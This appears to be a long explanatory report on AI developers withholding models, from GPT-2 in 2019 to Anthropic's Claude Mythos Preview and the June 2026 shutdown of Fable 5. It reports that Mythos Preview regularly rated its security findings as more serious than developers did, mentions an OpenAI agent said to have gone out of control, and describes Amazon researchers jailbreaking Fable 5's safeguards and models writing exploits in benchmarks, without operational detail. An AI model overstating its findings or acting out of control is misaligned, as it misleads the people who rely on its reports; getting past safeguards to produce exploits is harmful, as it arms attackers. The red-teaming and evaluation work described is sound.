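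The objection that others would copy the model was right, as OpenAI had expected. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum* to his explanation, he conceded that his version would have had less impact than OpenAI's, but he thought that publishing it would undermine his message. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their replication in August, partly to show that replicating the model was feasible.

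Withholding the full model gave OpenAI about six months before something similar was public. The gain may have been smaller, because Clark suspects that the decision itself encouraged people to copy GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong. He thinks fewer people would have replicated the model if OpenAI had just published it. Nobody can check this, but it fits the motive the Brown students gave.

OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Some critics were cautious. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, set out a case for releasing the model but did not say that OpenAI should have done so.

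### What did the lack of harm show?

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The public had by then had the 774-million-parameter version for less than three months, and had never had OpenAI's full model. The finding was therefore mostly about weaker models and people who discuss their plans on forums. It was useful evidence about those people, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had thought. Later accounts often treat the finding as proof that the fear was baseless, but it could not show what would happen after the full release.

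The years after November were a better test, and GPT-2 seems to have done very little harm. Carlini (2025) writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that it caused "exactly zero damage to anyone", though no one can be that certain, because spammers don't disclose which software they use. Clark wrote in 2024 that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. OpenAI also failed to foresee that people would fill the web with low-grade text to make money, which Clark considers probably the most disruptive use of language models up to then.

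Clark says OpenAI erred partly because it asked what an evil version of itself would do with the technology. Few organisations are that skilled or well funded. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone else to use.

OpenAI was therefore wrong about how soon this kind of model would do damage, and how much. It does not follow that it was wrong to wait. In February it had a model that wrote much better than its predecessors, no studies of how people might misuse it, and no way to take back the weights once it had published them. It could end a delay at any time. If having the full model nine months earlier was worth 1 unit to the world, and a wave of automated fraud would have cost 200, then waiting was the better choice as long as it cut the chance of such a wave by more than half a percentage point. Nobody in February could have ruled that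 out. (The numbers are only an illustration, and anyone who values open research more highly will get a different answer.)

A developer could use this argument to keep any model private forever, because it can always say that release is permanent and that a little more time would do no harm. OpenAI avoided this by setting a date to reconsider, publishing smaller versions and looking for evidence that could change its mind. This made a short delay reasonable. Its mistake was to take its worries to the press when it had done so little to test them.

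### Later verdicts

OpenAI itself has become more critical of the decision. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". It said it had expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) to arrive in a sudden leap, and had therefore thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems as though they were powerful. OpenAI said it now prefers iterative deployment: releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards.

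Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said none of its caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He also worried that, under the new account, a company would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to justify not releasing a model.

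The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The announcement discusses fake news, impersonation and spam, and doesn't suggest that OpenAI was practising for a sudden leap. But he overstates how consistent the plan was, because in February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again, and the staged release came three months later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the critics of 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish the weights straight away, whereas iterative deployment is supposed to let a developer turn the model off if something goes wrong. He accepted that the concerns about GPT-2 "look silly now, but that's hindsight".

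In 2019 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, went to a dinner at OpenAI as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was unreasonable. He still thinks he was right about GPT-2, but only because the model was too weak to hurt anyone. He now thinks the people who warned that later models could do harm understood the more important point, which he had missed.

Clark concluded from GPT-2 that nobody can control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years. He put the cost of training the model at no more than about $100,000 in 2019 and no more than $500 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at around $20. Clark's conclusion is a strong argument against trying to withhold such a model permanently, but OpenAI had only hoped to gain time.

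The episode also damaged the credibility of later warnings. In 2026, when OpenAI reported that one of its agents had gone out of control, the computer scientist John Thickstun cited GPT-2 as a precedent in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*. He argued that investors hear OpenAI's warnings about the dangers of its AI as claims about how powerful it is.

### Other systems that developers withheld

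Several developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, the detector in the Middlebury study, which could also write fake news, and at first kept its larger versions private. But they argued that releasing such generators would help defenders, because the largest GROVER recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. Hugging Face withheld its larger conversational models, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, about the size of the version of GPT-2 that was already public.

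In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API, partly so that it could cut off people who misused the model. *Publication decisions for large language models* found that openly published models of similar ability arrived more than two years after GPT-3 became widely known. For GPT-2, the gap had been about six months. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, which made it too large for a couple of students to copy.

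Image generators spread faster. In May 2022, Google researchers described Imagen, which made realistic pictures from written descriptions, but withheld the code and a public demo because of the risk of misuse. By the end of August, anyone could download the weights of Stable Diffusion, which did much the same thing.

With voice cloning, the public product came first. The start-up ElevenLabs had been offering it to the public for more than a year when Microsoft described VALL-E 2 in 2024. VALL-E 2 could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording, and Microsoft warned that people could use it to impersonate others. Clark noted in *Import AI 377* that Microsoft was not releasing it yet. Microsoft was therefore withholding a better version of something that people could already buy.

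## How strong was the evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous?

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for weeks before withholding it in April 2026, whereas OpenAI had run almost no experiments on misuse when it withheld GPT-2. Outside groups soon added more tests of Mythos Preview. Most of the evidence is about hacking because that was the main reason Anthropic gave for withholding the model.

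### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports that the company chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's safety framework did not require this decision. The framework deals with catastrophes such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, and thousands of break-ins at hospitals and companies could do enormous damage without amounting to either. So Anthropic did not contradict itself by withholding the model while rating catastrophic risk as low.

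*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement, argued that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that models with similar skills would soon spread to people who might not use them safely. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access and offered them up to $100 million worth of free use. It added about 150 more organisations in June. Anthropic monitored the partners' hacking requests but did not block them, since that would have hindered their defensive work. It planned to test stronger safeguards on a weaker model before offering a model of this class to everyone, which it did in June.

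An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit for it, and usually take many more steps inside the victim's network. A model can be much better than earlier models at one of these tasks and only slightly better at another. Much of the argument about Mythos Preview came from people treating these tasks as a single skill.

### Writing exploits

The best evidence of danger is about exploits. Anthropic's main test used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and that Mozilla, its maker, had since fixed. The testers gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes and a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. The model had to pick a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that could copy a secret file, which code on a web page should never be able to do. It had five attempts starting from each group, 250 in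 all.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported 181 working exploits, and partial control in 29 more attempts. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. (The first author is the same Nicholas Carlini who had argued in 2019 that OpenAI was too cautious about GPT-2. He now works at Anthropic.)

Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which the model picked out wherever it started. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It could exploit four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier between the code on a web page and the rest of the computer, so none of these exploits alone would have let an attacker take over an ordinary user's machine. Carlini and colleagues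 said the model had separately written a browser exploit that did get past such barriers, but they published no details of it.

Outsiders could not check much of this in April. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that no public benchmark had been hard enough to measure the model. Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A group led by researchers at several universities built ExploitGym from 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other widely used programs, and gave each model two hours per flaw.

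| Test | Security protections | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 (250 attempts) | Off | 181 exploits | Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred attempts |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | On | 21 flaws exploited | 0 for every other model on the same set-up |
| ExploitGym (898 flaws) | Off | 157 flaws exploited | Opus 4.6: 15 |

The ExploitBench result matters most, because the model had to get past protections that the Firefox test lacked. One other model on the public scoreboard also fully exploited 2 of the 41 flaws, but only with its developer's private tools. One weakness is that Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although the ExploitBench team checked the transcripts. Mythos Preview was not unique even in the spring of 2026, because one other model could also often write exploits for the core of Linux on ExploitGym.

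All three tests used flaws that people had already found and repaired, so the model might have memorised a published solution. Carlini and colleagues had seen this happen in a few cases with Linux. Two pieces of evidence suggest that memorisation does not explain the results. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, described an exploit that followed a plan he had discussed in private and dismissed as too complicated. He knew of no public information about it. Anthropic also tested its models on 12 flaws in programs that manage digital money that became known only after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it stole $35 million in the simulation, about $15 million more than the next best model.

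*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index and fits a straight line to the best scores. Mythos Preview reached a score that the line predicted for about 7 months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about 3 months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. But even the low end of its interval puts Mythos Preview ahead of the trend, and Epoch AI concluded that it was a major advance in writing exploits.

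### Whole attacks, and one name for two versions

A working exploit is only one part of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

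The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, it lacked security software that companies often use, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had been given access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. Other outside testers, whose results Anthropic included in the system card, reported that the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The model also failed AISI's second simulation, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

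AISI then tested GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both models averaged around 22 steps on The Last Ones. On 30 April Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but already generally available. If an equally capable model was on sale and no disaster had followed, it seemed hard for Anthropic to justify treating Mythos Preview as too dangerous to sell.

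But AISI had tested an early checkpoint, a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic saved before it finished training the model. The project's partners got a later, stronger version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 when AISI tested it. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took this to mean that the model had gained new abilities in the month since its launch. According to Epoch AI, however, partners had access to the stronger version from 7 April.

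People who called the two models equal were therefore right about the version AISI tested, but Anthropic was withholding a better one. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that outsiders had tested an early snapshot, but the public knew both versions by the same name.

Easy tests added to the confusion, because a test can't show which of two models is better when both score close to full marks. On Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic used on each of ten tries. The harder benchmarks that came out in May could distinguish between such models.

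The stronger version did lead, but other models were not far behind. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, also took over all of The Last Ones in its best attempt.

### Finding flaws

Anthropic's most widely reported claim was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

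Few people could check the rest, because over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in April and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published a hash, a short string of characters that is computed from a document and identifies it. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can compute its hash and compare the two to confirm that the document existed in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about what the document contains.

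The partners' results were easier to see. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 organisations in the project recorded in public databases. The total was 2.42 times the 2025 monthly average in April and 3.62 times in May. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

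These numbers show that the partners found many more flaws, but not that the model was the only reason. The partners had up to $100 million in free credits, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort of its own. More searching can find more flaws even if the model is no better at finding them. The comparison between the two versions of Firefox has the same weakness unless Mozilla searched both equally hard, and Anthropic did not say how much computing each search used.

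The result from curl suggested that the model was less dangerous. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Stenberg, curl's lead developer, accepted an offer of access to the model but never got it. Somebody who did have access used the model to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's security team decided that one was a real flaw of low severity, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as security flaws, and nearly all of those were real.

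Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more for security flaws. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools, and he attributed most of the excitement to marketing. He added that curl was only one program, and that the first tools had naturally found the easiest bugs.

Curl was an unusually hard test because others had already searched it, leaving fewer flaws for even the best searcher to find. But the test was still informative. New reports of suspected flaws kept reaching Stenberg while he was writing about the scan, so there was probably more to find, and a model far better than its predecessors should have found some of it, though a second or third scan might have done so.

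### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair security flaws. He gave eight of these models the faulty code from two of the flaws. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of words), recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, and another worked out part of it.

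Fort had made the task much easier for the models by picking out the right function from a huge codebase, explaining what it was for, and in some cases hinting at the kind of mistake to look for. He said himself that they would do worse in a real search.

A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this check and published the results. Of the six models he tested three times each, only one correctly cleared the repaired code every time, and three got it wrong every time. A model that gives the same answer before and after the repair has not shown that it can recognise the flaw.

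Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, tested models on the same two flaws without hints in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Three leading commercial models and two from Chinese developers each got eight attempts to find each flaw in the complete file. None found either flaw reliably, and none described one completely. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD flaw, naming the right function and part of the cause in two of its eight attempts. When Semgrep gave the models only the faulty function, all three commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, so most of the difficulty was in knowing where to look.

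Fort responded to this kind of criticism by building a simple program that searches the code for flaws. It gives a cheap model every file, asks for possible flaws, and then has the model review its own findings several times. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that six models used this way each found the FreeBSD flaw in at least one of three runs, and that five of the six always cleared the repaired version. He also scanned all of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's core. All of the work, including other experiments, cost under $100. The scan left hundreds of possible flaws, and AISLE examined the 30 or 40 that looked most likely. A FreeBSD developer confirmed that at least one was a previously unknown bug.

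In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran Fort's program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. The program could detect the FreeBSD flaw but buried it among false alarms. Cheap models can therefore find some of what Mythos Preview found, if someone is willing to sort through their mistakes.

AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells a complete system that works with models from many developers, so it gains if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Anthropic sells the model, so it has the opposite interest. Fort later advertised AISLE in a post called *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which compares the company's tally of discovered flaws with Anthropic's. But he also published his transcripts and the results that hurt his case, which makes his evidence more trustworthy than his advertising.

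*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that sceptics widely cited Fort's experiment as evidence that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated the model's abilities. Fort's own claim was narrower. He had written that Mythos Preview was almost certainly outstanding, and that its most creative exploits were beyond what the small models had managed. He complained that Anthropic made the ability to find flaws seem more exclusive than it was.

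Anthropic ran one test that gave each model the same number of attempts. It started each model once from roughly 7,000 places in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at a higher level. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two mildest levels and reached the top level, complete control, on ten programs.

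Mythos Preview caused about twice as many mild crashes per attempt as Opus 4.6, but it was more expensive. Anthropic charged partners who had used up their free credits $25 per million input tokens, while Opus 4.6 cost $5. If both models used the same number of tokens, a defender could have run Opus 4.6 five times for the price of one run of Mythos Preview. Five runs would find fewer than five times as many flaws as one, because many would be repeats. But they might find twice as many, so the test can't show which model was the better value.

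Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in June. It judged that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at this. It could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was on a fixed budget. The claim of a leap in finding flaws was therefore much less well supported than the claim about writing exploits.

### False alarms

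Epoch AI thought the model's real advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This matters because people have to check every report. If one tool produces 110 reports and another produces 10,000, and both include the same 100 real flaws, only the first is much use to a small team of volunteers or an attacker short of time.

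In April, Anthropic had not published the numbers needed to judge its evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given a false-positive rate (how often it reports flaws that are not there). She also complained that Anthropic stopped experts from checking its claims by refusing even limited access for independent evaluation. AISI and a few others did have access, but Anthropic chose them. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, made the same point about false alarms in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* and said that Anthropic had shown the public only a "highlight reel".

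Anthropic had published one related figure. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But agreement about severity is not a false-positive rate, and the 198 reports may not have been typical, because Anthropic's practice was to send reviewers the bugs that seemed most serious. Anthropic had a better answer for memory errors, which made up most of the flaws it described. A tool can confirm these automatically by detecting when the program misuses memory, and Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false alarms in FFmpeg. The objection was stronger for flaws that no tool can confirm automatically.

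The May update answered part of the objection. By then Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical. From these rates, Anthropic estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

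Anthropic still had not made the comparison with ordinary security tools that Khlaaf had asked for. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the details. He also said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but he offered no test to support this.

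A later count made the model's findings look less impressive. Almost five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, examined Anthropic's public list of findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the list. Developers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Of the flaws that both Claude and the affected programs' developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the developers only 51.3%.

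Garrity thought that so many withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the checked findings were real. The withdrawals are a reason for concern, but nearly 2,100 reports were still awaiting a fix. Withdrawing a report is probably quicker than repairing a flaw, so the final proportions could be quite different. The difference in ratings is harder to dismiss. It suggests that Mythos Preview regularly exaggerated how serious its findings were, at least by the standards of the people who know the software best, though it doesn't show whether other models exaggerate more.

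### What would attackers have done?

In all of these tests, somebody told the model what to attack. None of the tests measured how many criminals would use the model, whom they would target, or how much more damage they would do with it than with their existing tools. Anthropic said the consequences of such models spreading "could be severe", but gave no probability.

Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This suggests that the model could enable people who now lack the skill to carry out dangerous attacks, but it is an anecdote about a few engineers at an AI company. For biological weapons, Anthropic had run trials in which people with scientific training used the model to plan dangerous work and experts judged the results, but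 it reported no similar trial for hacking.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, noted that much of the real damage comes from flaws that are already public, because many people are slow to install patches. An attacker doesn't have to discover these flaws, and the patch itself shows where each one was. The attacker still needs an exploit, which by Anthropic's account used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks to write. The exploit tests may therefore have been stronger evidence of danger than the thousands of new flaws in the headlines.

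Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had been on sale to the public since the spring without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic withheld, and a few weeks is a short time to look for a rare event.

Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They based this on automated testing tools, which security experts once feared would help attackers but which defenders now rely on. They were less confident about the short run, when attackers might have the advantage if developers released such models carelessly. Epoch AI predicted that general release would probably cause a big increase in successful attacks unless people fixed their software much faster.

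Both predictions are reasonable, but neither includes an estimate of how large the increase would be. Anthropic roughly estimates that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. If releasing Mythos Preview had raised that by 1% for a year, the extra damage would have been $5 billion. A 0.01% rise would have added $50 million, which the benefits of release might easily have outweighed. The 181 exploits that the model wrote for Firefox are consistent with either figure. The actual damage would have depended on how many criminals paid for access and how quickly thousands of organisations updated their software, and no benchmark measured either.

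## Why was a similar model released two months later, then shut down?

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it decided the safeguards were strong enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to shut the model down, because researchers at Amazon had got past some of the safeguards. The government and Anthropic both knew what Amazon had found but disagreed about whether it made the model too dangerous to leave on sale.

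### What Anthropic released in June

Anthropic described the new model as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, and offered it in two versions.

| | Mythos Preview (April) | Fable 5 (June) | Mythos 5 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Older | New | Same as Fable 5 |
| Users | Approved organisations | Anyone | Approved organisations |
| Requests for help with hacking | Allowed | Sent to Claude Opus 4.8 | Allowed |
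| Price per million input tokens | $25 | $10 | $10 |

Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). They were deliberately too broad. Most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, even though most people presumably asked for harmless reasons. Anthropic later called this a safety margin. If the classifiers also stop many harmless requests, someone who gets slightly past them will usually get only something harmless.

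In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

The safeguards did well in tests. When nobody tried to evade them, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tests. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Outsiders invited by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic disclosed this at launch.

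### How the shutdown happened

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers promptly told Anthropic about their jailbreak. The government heard about it partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

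The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, could use either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it took both versions offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

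The order surprised Anthropic partly because the government had known about the launch in advance. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

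### What the government feared

The government's reason, according to Lutnick's letter, was the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, which wanted to first make sure the government's own security systems were strong enough.

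Amazon's jailbreak can't be the only reason for the order, which also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so they didn't need a jailbreak. Officials' fear that the models would end up in the wrong hands explains its inclusion better, and that fear began before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan describe a dispute over who could use Mythos Preview. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. By then the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls.

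Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This political quarrel makes it harder to tell how much weight officials gave to Amazon's finding, though it doesn't show that they invented the danger.

### Why Anthropic thought the finding was minor

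Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. Anthropic also tested whether eight models could write the demonstration code, and all of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

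Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be using. Every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that a single narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Security experts mostly sided with Anthropic in public. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what was in it. She thought the researchers had got the model to do work that defenders need from AI. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

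Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about what this jailbreak unlocked, but even if this one exposed nothing dangerous, the government also had to consider what the next one might unlock. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its safeguards to block requests well short of the dangerous ones, and that Amazon had only got into this safety margin. A source familiar with the government's thinking called the company "overly confident" and said that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

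Neither side published an estimate of how likely a worse jailbreak was. They also had reason to fear different mistakes. Wrongly leaving the model online might let a hostile intelligence service use it, while a needless shutdown would mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers. As Rudner's argument implies, both could read Amazon's report correctly and still disagree about whether the evidence of safety was strong enough.

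### What each side accepted

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Sobhan reports that, according to Lutnick, the company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It did not concede that the finding had justified the order, and in its 30 June account it still treated the jailbreak as minor.

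The government gave way too. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that officials had insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. The officials settled for safeguards that Anthropic says it expects people to bypass sometimes. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not say the order had been a mistake, and he reserved the right to reimpose it. On the same day, the CIA director compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

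Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the model the government restricted on 12 June differed from the one it approved on 30 June by one narrow classifier and a set of promises. Officials may have cared more about the promises, because these gave them information about future models and some influence over how Anthropic releases them.

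The government and Anthropic also had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. A shared scale would have helped the two sides identify what they disagreed about, although they could still have differed on what score justifies a shutdown.

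### Did the release show that the April claim was hype?

Some people had suspected since April that the warning about Mythos Preview was marketing. The June release could look like proof, because it was unclear how a model that had really been too dangerous in April could be safe in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* said that Anthropic had treated the model as so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, then released a public version less than three months later.

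This inference works only if Anthropic released in June what it had withheld in April, and if nothing else that affects the danger had changed. Neither was true. In April, Anthropic withheld a model that would help with hacking when asked. In June, it released to the public a model that passed such requests to a weaker one, and it still restricted the version that would help. A photo caption in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reads "Anthropic initially deemed the model too dangerous to release", but "the model" does not distinguish between Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

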